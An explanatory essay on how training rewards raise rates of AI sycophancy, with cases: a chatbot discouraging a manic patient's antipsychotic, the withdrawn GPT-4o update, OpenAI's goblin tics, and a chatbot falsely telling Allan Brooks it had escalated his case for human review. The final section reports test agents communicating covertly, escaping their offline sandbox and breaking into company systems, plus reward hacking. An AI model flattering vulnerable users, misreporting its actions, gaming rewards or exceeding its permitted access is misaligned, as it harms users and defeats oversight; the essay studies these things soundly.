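# Why training-incentive explanations account for tendencies but not individual AI incidents

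## Two questions about a harmful output

When an AI system gives an answer that harms someone, its developer often explains the answer by the system's training. For example, the system praises users because its training rewarded answers that users liked, and users like praise. A training-incentive explanation like this one appeals to what the reward or the training data favored and leaves out the model's internal workings. It can be correct about how a system behaves in general without explaining why one particular conversation went wrong.

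*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes such a conversation. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took hallucinogenic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next week he hardly slept, came to believe that something had rewired and perfected his brain, and talked at length with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. He asked it what mania was, probably after he had reached the emergency department. ChatGPT named loss of insight as the usual sign of mania, then added, "But you're here, checking in, wanting care. That's strength." Elsewhere in the chat, it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He declined the drug and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and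 he recovered over the following weeks.

The answer about mania raises two questions. Why does this model flatter people more often than the model before it, and why did it flatter this man in this conversation, with this result? The questions require mostly different evidence, though an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to the other. Researchers can find out whether a model flatters more than its predecessor by giving both models many prompts and counting the flattering replies. Explaining the reply this man received requires his transcript, his account settings and some idea of what else the model might have produced at that point.

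OpenAI has answered the question about frequency, at least for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users too much. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken reported for the BBC that the company attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Gerken also quoted the praise that one user said ChatGPT gave them for deciding to stop taking medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is about the default personality of a product with 500 million weekly users, and an explanation at that scale doesn't cover any particular user's conversation.

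Shah and Morrin faced the same gap, starting from the transcript of the man's chat. They found no sign in it that he had asked for support or for any particular manner of answering. They suggest that he may have asked for the tone in a separate chat they did not have, or that the replies may simply have matched GPT-4o's documented behavior at the time, but they do not choose between these explanations. They also do not date the conversation, so it is unknown whether he was talking to the withdrawn version.

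### How a model comes to flatter

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. In an example from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a well-trained model given "to be or not to" puts most of the probability on "be". In a step called sampling, software around the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. The software can instead pick the most likely token every time, but long replies then tend to become repetitive. Sampling is one reason the same input can produce different answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, lists inconsistent outputs from identical inputs as a shortcoming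 of current systems.

The model's context is everything it receives before it answers, and the user's latest message is often a small part of it. The context also includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which the user normally does not see), any notes the product has kept from earlier chats, the conversation so far, and text returned by tools such as a web search. The model computes its probabilities from the whole context, so changing any part of it can change them.

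Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model predicts the next token badly. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but, as CSET points out, struggles to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore go on to post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A response's score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines several such signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each counts relative to the others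 shapes the model's behavior.

A language model can learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models earn high rewards without doing what their developers wanted, traces this to the people who rate answers, who may prefer answers that affirm their own views. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters' judgments, and it learns to associate agreement with a good rating. When developers then train the language model against the reward model, agreeing with the user reliably earns a high score, whether or not the user is right. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts support.

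This is a good training-incentive explanation because the proposed cause could have been at work well before the man opened his first chat. But a reward shifts probabilities over a very large range of possible conversations, and the explanation can be true even if no rater or engineer ever considered how ChatGPT should answer a sleepless man in a hospital who asks about mania.

### Tendencies and incidents

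A tendency is the rate at which a model shows a behavior over a stated set of prompts or conversations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy this way (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). It considers only prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief, marks each answer as agreeing with that belief or not, and defines a model's sycophancy over the whole distribution of such prompts. The choice of prompts is part of the definition because the rate can vary with the prompts. A model might flatter the user in 2% of conversations about tax returns and 30% of conversations about the user's poetry, and just calling the model "sycophantic" would hide that difference.

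An incident is a single dated event in which an AI system's output or action led, or contributed, to harm. It has no rate because it happened once, in a context that will probably never recur word for word. The man's refusal of olanzapine counts as an incident if we go by the reasons he gave, though Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of the illness itself.

His transcript also shows that a tendency doesn't determine every answer. In the same chat where it praised his strength, ChatGPT advised him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Unless OpenAI changed the model partway through, the same training produced both the sober replies and the flattering ones, so training alone cannot explain the difference. The explanation must also include something in his messages or the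 randomness in how the model generates replies.

Rewards during training make a model more likely to give some kinds of answers. The context then determines which of the learned probabilities apply, and sampling from them produces one output. The person who reads it acts on it or ignores it, and harm may or may not result. A training-incentive explanation covers the first of these steps, from reward to learned probabilities.

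In the man's case, the evidence about the middle of the chain is unusually good because the chat survives, but it is poorer elsewhere. The model's context may have included material from other chats that is not in the transcript. Psilocybin (the active drug in the mushrooms), lack of sleep, gambling debts and a bereavement all affected his state, and Shah and Morrin found it difficult to separate their influence from the chatbot's. The man later put the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or another health professional. This is weak evidence that the choice of model mattered, because it is a single answer and he does not mention whether the other model was given the long conversation.

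### Smoking and one smoker's cancer

The step from a rate to a single event is an old problem in the study of causes. Hitchcock, in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, contrasts "Smoking causes lung cancer" with "David's smoking caused him to develop lung cancer". The first is a general causal claim, which says that one kind of thing raises the rate of another, while the second is a single-case causal claim, which says that one particular event brought about another. Philosophers also call these type causation and token causation, the terms used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022).

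The general claim that smoking causes lung cancer is very well established. People who smoke are 15 to 30 times more likely to get lung cancer than people who do not, according to *Lung Cancer Risk Factors*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency. But this does not show that smoking caused David's cancer. Smoking does not guarantee lung cancer, since some smokers never develop it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* points out. The disease also has other causes. In the United States, 10% to 20% of lung cancers, or 20,000 to 40,000 a year, occur in people who never smoked or smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes in their lives, according to the CDC's *Lung Cancer Among People Who Never Smoked*. Radon, a natural gas that builds up in houses, contributes to some of these cases.

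Radon gets into smokers' houses too. If David's house had radon, his cancer might have come from the gas, from the cigarettes, or from both together, since radon carries a higher risk for smokers. On an older page, *Risk Factors*, the CDC said that when a person with several risk factors develops lung cancer, it does not know how much each one contributed.

In David's case, the inference might fail only because we don't know what caused the outcome. But it also fails in an invented case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy where we do know. Patricia has a terminal disease, but she dies of a morphine overdose that she receives through a clerical error. Her disease causes death in general, and she had the disease and died, but the disease did not kill her.

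A single-case claim can also be true when no general claim supports it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, although hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. Likewise, a model that rarely flatters anyone could produce one disastrous piece of flattery in an unusual enough context, and its low rate of flattery would be no evidence that this had not happened.

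Rates are still evidence about single cases. With a ratio of 15 or 30, cigarettes are normally the best bet for the cause of David's cancer, but how strong a bet is depends on the size of the ratio. When OpenAI explained its April update, it called the new version "noticeably more sycophantic" but gave no figure, which supports only a weak bet about any one reply.

For the man and his chatbot, the general claim would be that rewarding what users like makes flattery more frequent. The single-case claim would be that this reward caused the answer he got about mania and, through that answer, contributed to his refusal of the drug. Philosophers dispute whether a tendency explains its instances at all, but on either view the single-case claim needs evidence beyond the general claim. CSET lists the data, training goal, architecture, surrounding system and context among the factors that jointly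 produce a model's behavior, and concludes that the question "Why did the AI do that?" has many answers.

Training is one of those answers, and often an important one. A training-incentive explanation may be true, and may contribute to an explanation of an incident, without settling why the incident occurred. Even if OpenAI's account held for the version the man was using, we would still not know whether another response sampled from the same probabilities would have given him a plain description of mania, or whether he would have taken the olanzapine after reading one.

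## How a reward raises the rate of a behavior

Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model has written. A reply the model never produces never gets a score, so a reward mostly strengthens behavior the model already shows. If a model sometimes flatters users, and its flattering replies tend to score higher than its plain ones, training makes flattery more common. A simple formula relates the size of the increase to the difference in score.

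### The arithmetic of a reward

If the reward were the only consideration, training would ideally end with all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts away from the model it started as. Take a single prompt, and let old(y) be the starting model's probability of giving reply y, new(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward for y. The best new probabilities are those that maximize

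average of R(y) − β × average of log(new(y) / old(y))

Both averages are taken over replies from the trained model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

The maximum has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation uses a constant λ, the same for every reply, and sets the derivative for each new(y) to zero:

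R(y) − β × (log(new(y) / old(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

new(y) = old(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s.

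Now suppose that every flattering reply to the prompt earns the reward r₁ and every plain reply earns r₀. Adding up the formula over all the flattering replies multiplies their total probability by exp(r₁/β)/Z, and adding it up over the plain ones multiplies theirs by exp(r₀/β)/Z. Dividing the first total by the second removes Z:

new odds of flattery = old odds of flattery × exp((r₁ − r₀) / β)

The odds are the probability of a flattering reply divided by the probability of a plain one.

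Suppose that, with the rest of the context fixed, the starting model flatters the user in 4% of its replies to one prompt, prompt A, and the trained model does so in 12%. The odds of flattery rise from 4/96 (about 0.042) to 12/88 (about 0.136), a factor of about 3.27. The natural logarithm of 3.27 is about 1.19, so the reward for flattery must have exceeded the reward for a plain reply by about 1.19β. If β is 0.1, the gap is only about 0.12 points, which someone reading scored replies could easily miss. The formula multiplies odds, so the same gap would change the rate by a different amount on a prompt with a different starting rate.

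In practice, some flattering replies score better than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that the multiplier then becomes the average of exp(R/β) over the starting model's flattering replies, divided by the same average over its plain replies. Because the exponential weights high scores heavily, a few flattering replies with very high rewards can raise the rate even if flattering replies score worse on average.

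The formula has no term for who sent prompt A or which reply the software draws. Over many draws, about 12 in 100 replies to prompt A will flatter, and the formula holds equally for those 12 and the other 88. It is also an idealization, because real training only approaches this optimum, and OpenAI's description of how it trains ChatGPT does not mention a penalty for drift.

### Why flattery might earn a higher reward

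The formula explains sycophancy only if something gives sycophantic replies the higher reward, and there is evidence that human raters do. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference judgments that Anthropic had collected. They found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing a model against such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

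*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* looked for the gap in reward models. The researchers took factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

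They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept only the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored better and fell on the others. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the measured difference in reward between agreeing and correcting predicted which way the behavior would move. On most questions, though, these reward models favored the correction.

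Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic even when raters have shown no preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers have released its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with an objection such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

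OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one "chosen" and one "rejected", without a separate reward model. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model wrote the chosen reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's replies the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%.

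Swapping the labels changes only the direction of the preference, so this is strong evidence that the preference data caused the rise. Yet the data contain no obvious sycophancy. Only 11 examples show a user correcting the model on a fact, and in those both replies comply with a reasonable request. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. The model seems to have picked up a slight difference between the two writers that is present throughout the dataset. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not reduce the behavior, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction from removing 30,000. If OLMo 3's developers had attributed the behavior to human raters who like agreement, they would have identified the right stage of training but the wrong incentive.

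Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, including OLMo 3, after each stage of training. Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3's biggest rise, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewarded answers a computer can check.

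The two studies conflict less than it seems. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic on all three of their tests, though by a few points at most. Both groups found that another model, Tülu 3, gave in to objections less often after its own preference training. The size of the effect on OLMo 3 probably differed because the tests did. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and pressed the model with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. Under that pressure, OLMo 3 already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training, compared with 12% on the test with short challenges.

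Both studies cover only small models. Yang and colleagues add that larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had been through preference training, so human preferences may have entered through that data. For a much larger commercial model with private training data, such as GPT-4o, the research makes a reward for flattery a plausible cause of sycophancy, but also gives reasons to check the other training stages before settling on one.

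### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

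OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

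The formula shows how this could happen without any single signal being badly wrong. When a developer adds up several signals, the reward gap for flattery is the weighted sum of their gaps. In an invented example, the primary signal scores flattering replies one point lower than plain ones. Used alone, it gives a gap of −1, so training reduces flattery. If the developer adds a thumbs signal that scores flattering replies two points higher, and weights the primary signal 0.6 and the thumbs signal 0.4, the gap becomes 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2. Training then increases flattery, even though the primary signal still scores it one point lower.

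OpenAI's required pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The new model's results on standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that flatters them will do well on both the reward and the test.

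Accounts of the warnings differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes a version called HH that did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. If so, people at OpenAI had noticed the tendency before the launch, even though no one had measured it.

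The problem may also have been older than the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, weeks before the release, from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails do not measure how often ChatGPT flattered users, but they are a reason to think the update raised a rate that was already above zero.

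The thumbs signal probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, but its share is unknown. Comparing the versions before and after April 25 gives good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI does not describe training a version without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

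### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI published a much more thorough investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often, usually as metaphors. The investigation began in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and included creature words at the suggestion of a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

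With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To compare the rates, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342
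- Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

So "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

This does not yet show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", and a model with those instructions might talk about goblins regardless of what its training had rewarded. OpenAI therefore examined outputs its models had produced during reinforcement learning. It compared how each reward signal had scored outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin and outputs for the same task that did not. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, though OpenAI does not say by how much. Because both outputs in each comparison answered the same task, the result can't be due to some tasks inviting more goblins than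 others.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI found that the rate of goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt, and concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, later produced a similar spread in small models. They trained each model on example replies containing the word "goblin", always under the same system prompt, and then tested it under others. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts rarely appeared outside them. The models learned by imitation rather than from a reward, so the experiment does not reproduce what happened at OpenAI. But it shows that a habit can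 spread beyond the setting in which a model learned it, and that the extent varies enough that developers have to measure it.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could have carried the habit from one model to the next. Rewarded outputs contained creature words, developers reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the words from those examples. In the formula, each round then starts from a higher old probability. If prompt A went through a second round with the same reward gap, the odds of flattery would again rise by a factor of 3.27, raising its rate from 12% to about 31%. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

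This is a stronger account of a tendency than the one OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, mainly because OpenAI measured the reward as well as the behavior. It found that the rate rose with particular releases, that the rate was far higher in one group of responses, and that the reward signal gave the behavior higher scores on matched tasks. It also tracked the behavior's spread during training instead of assuming it. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would explain these results poorly, as OpenAI points out, because it should have affected all the personalities more evenly. All of this evidence concerns large numbers of responses, and determining whether the reward caused any one mention of a goblin requires a separate calculation.

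OpenAI has not published mention rates for a model trained after it removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that change took the Nerdy system prompt out of use without changing the model's training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

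*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with two AI judges that had different stated preferences. It showed that a judge's preference could pass into a model through the scores alone. The paper then split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and a part that reflected only the difference between them. The difference part made up a few percent of the variation in the reward. In both settings tested, training on the average alone still taught the model the format of the task, but the preference no longer passed to it.

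## What the conversation and the setting add

### One reward, three prompts

Because the formula multiplies odds, the effect of a reward depends on how likely the rewarded reply already was. On prompt A, flattery rose from 4% of replies to 12%. Two more invented prompts have the same reward gap, so training also multiplies their odds of flattery by 3.27. In prompt B, a user shares a first poem and asks whether to send it to a magazine, and the starting model flatters in 50% of its replies. In prompt C, a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, and the starting model flatters in 0.1% of its replies.

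On prompt B the odds rise from 1 to 3.27, so the rate becomes 3.27/4.27, or about 77%. On prompt C they rise from 1/999 to about 0.0033, so the rate becomes about 0.33%.

| Prompt | Before training | After training | Extra flattering replies per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 800 |
| B | 50% | about 77% | about 2,660 |
| C | 0.1% | about 0.33% | about 23 |

The same incentive adds more than a hundred times as many flattering replies on prompt B as on prompt C. But the rate of flattery more than triples on C and rises by only about half on B, so "training tripled the flattery" would be roughly right only for C. Anyone applying a general figure to one conversation has to know which prompt that conversation resembles.

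Assuming a uniform gap is a simplification, because people reward agreement more on some subjects than on others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments about which of two responses was better. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user. The paper calculated a margin, which was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers. It was +3.4 points among crowdworkers employed by Anthropic, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries.

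Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these judgments, so the margins indicate the direction of an incentive, not the behavior that training would produce. But the direction still matters. If prompt B's reward gap were the same size but had the opposite sign, training would divide the odds of flattery by 3.27, and flattery would fall from 50% to about 23%.

### Profiles, memory and long conversations

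The arithmetic above treats each prompt as the whole context. Several experiments have measured how much the rest of the context, such as a user profile or a long conversation, changes the replies.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Without added context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the invented person directly before the message, the rate rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect.

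The profile had less effect when it was further from the message. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and coding between the two, the rate was 2.42 points above the baseline. The technical material on its own lowered the rate slightly. A long conversation with personal content and no profile raised the rate by about two points, even when the conversation belonged to a different person.

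The user's manner made a larger difference than any of this. Messages that signalled little openness to disagreement received inappropriate agreement 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the most open ones. The messages were written separately, not reworded from a single original, so some of the difference may come from their topics.

The same study included a training experiment in which an AI judge scored a small model's replies by how well they expressed a value such as supportiveness, and in a second run by how well they expressed the opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the two versions' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 2.95 points, averaged over 20 values. This was a smaller change than adding a paragraph about the user made to the average rate of the other 14 models. A result from one small model doesn't establish whether training or context matters more in general,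 especially since the researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy.

Invented people may not resemble real users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile based on that history.

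| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

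The memory profile raised the rate from 36% to 69% in Claude and from 73% to 89% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The increase in percentage points was about half as large in GPT 4.1 Mini, but that model started much closer to 100%. The effects are similar when measured in odds, which rose by a factor of about 4 in Claude and about 3 in GPT 4.1 Mini.

For three of the models, a profile of the student had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. This may be partly because the researchers supplied the profile through a prompt about personalization, and the models may have responded to that prompt as well as to the facts about the student. Conversation length alone had no consistent effect. Unrelated conversations, padded to the same length as the students' own, raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini, whereas the technical material in the Meta study by Bhattacharjee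 and colleagues slightly reduced it.

The software around a model also affects its behavior. The Nerdy personality showed how one system prompt can concentrate a habit in a small part of a product. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found large differences between using what should be the same model on the ChatGPT website and using it through the API, the programming interface that researchers normally use for tests. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. Half took place on the website, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand, and half went through the API.

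Human graders scored each reply for flattery, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high on these harmful behaviors through the API as on the website, but it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. The difference was smaller and reversed for GPT-5. OpenAI describes the API versions as the models behind ChatGPT, so the differences presumably come from system prompts, filters or other software, but the experiment could not show which.

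Averages also hid how behavior changed within a conversation. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less and less after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly toward the end, when a user in trouble might need it more. The same API model also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in a test, and in October the proportions were roughly reversed. A test run two months after an incident may therefore measure a different model from the one the injured user talked to, even if the name is the same.

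This is relevant to the man who asked ChatGPT about mania. In some models, a profile of a few sentences would have been enough to shift the probabilities appreciably, and Shah and Morrin would not have seen that profile in his transcript.

### Allan Brooks's million words

Experiments measure how much a kind of context changes the rate of a behavior, while a transcript records the specific context one person was in. The transcript of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, is exceptionally long. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness and spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the technology the world runs on was in imminent danger. He believed this for about three weeks, until another chatbot,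 Google's Gemini, helped him stop.

After Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that several critical reports had been submitted for human review. ChatGPT had no way to do this, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full record, found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had gained the ability since he left.

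Adler also ran classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had already attributed the conversation partly to sycophancy. The transcript makes that explanation much more specific by showing how often ChatGPT was sycophantic and in what order events happened. A reader can check which of the grand claims came from Brooks, which came from ChatGPT, and how ChatGPT replied when he expressed doubt. The transcript also shows ChatGPT telling a frightened Brooks that a review was under way, which the word "sycophancy" describes poorly because it is not flattery. An explanation of why training favors praise would not lead anyone to look for this behavior, which may have discouraged him from looking for help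 elsewhere.

The 85% is hard to interpret because there is no comparison figure. If ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly in 85% of its replies to anyone with a grand theory, Brooks's conversation was ordinary for that kind of user, and the general tendency explains most of what he read. If the usual figure was 20%, something in his conversation raised the rate. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues somewhat supports the first possibility. In their conversations on delusional themes, even GPT-5, the less sycophantic of the two models, averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. But the experiment used an invented user and different categories from Adler's.

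The 200 messages are also not independent observations. Each reply became part of the context for the next, so a single early endorsement could have led to many later ones. If ChatGPT had plainly corrected the first grand claim, Brooks might have dropped the idea, or he might have pressed until it agreed. The transcript records only what happened, so someone would have to replay parts of it to the model many times to learn how likely other outcomes were.

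Some of what went wrong lies outside both the transcript and training. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect this kind of over-validation but had not connected them to its safety process. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and quoting the conversation, and mostly got generic replies, including advice on personalization settings. Adler attributes cases like this to a mixture of product design, the model's tendencies, the way some people talk to chatbots and the support companies provide. He does not say how much each contributed to Brooks's case, and he could not have determined that from the chat log.

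### The Hugging Face incident

An agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, can receive messages from other agents as part of its context. In July 2026, such messages contributed to a break-in during a routine test, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board, reached the internet, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the activity.

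OpenAI explains the incident on two levels: the tendencies the research model had acquired in training, and the conditions of this test.

One of the tendencies was reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and found that elaborate cheating became more common over one of the runs that contributed to the research model. Some of the cheating had earned a reward, which made more of it likely. The other tendency was unauthorized communication between agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from exercises in which agents had an official tool for working together.

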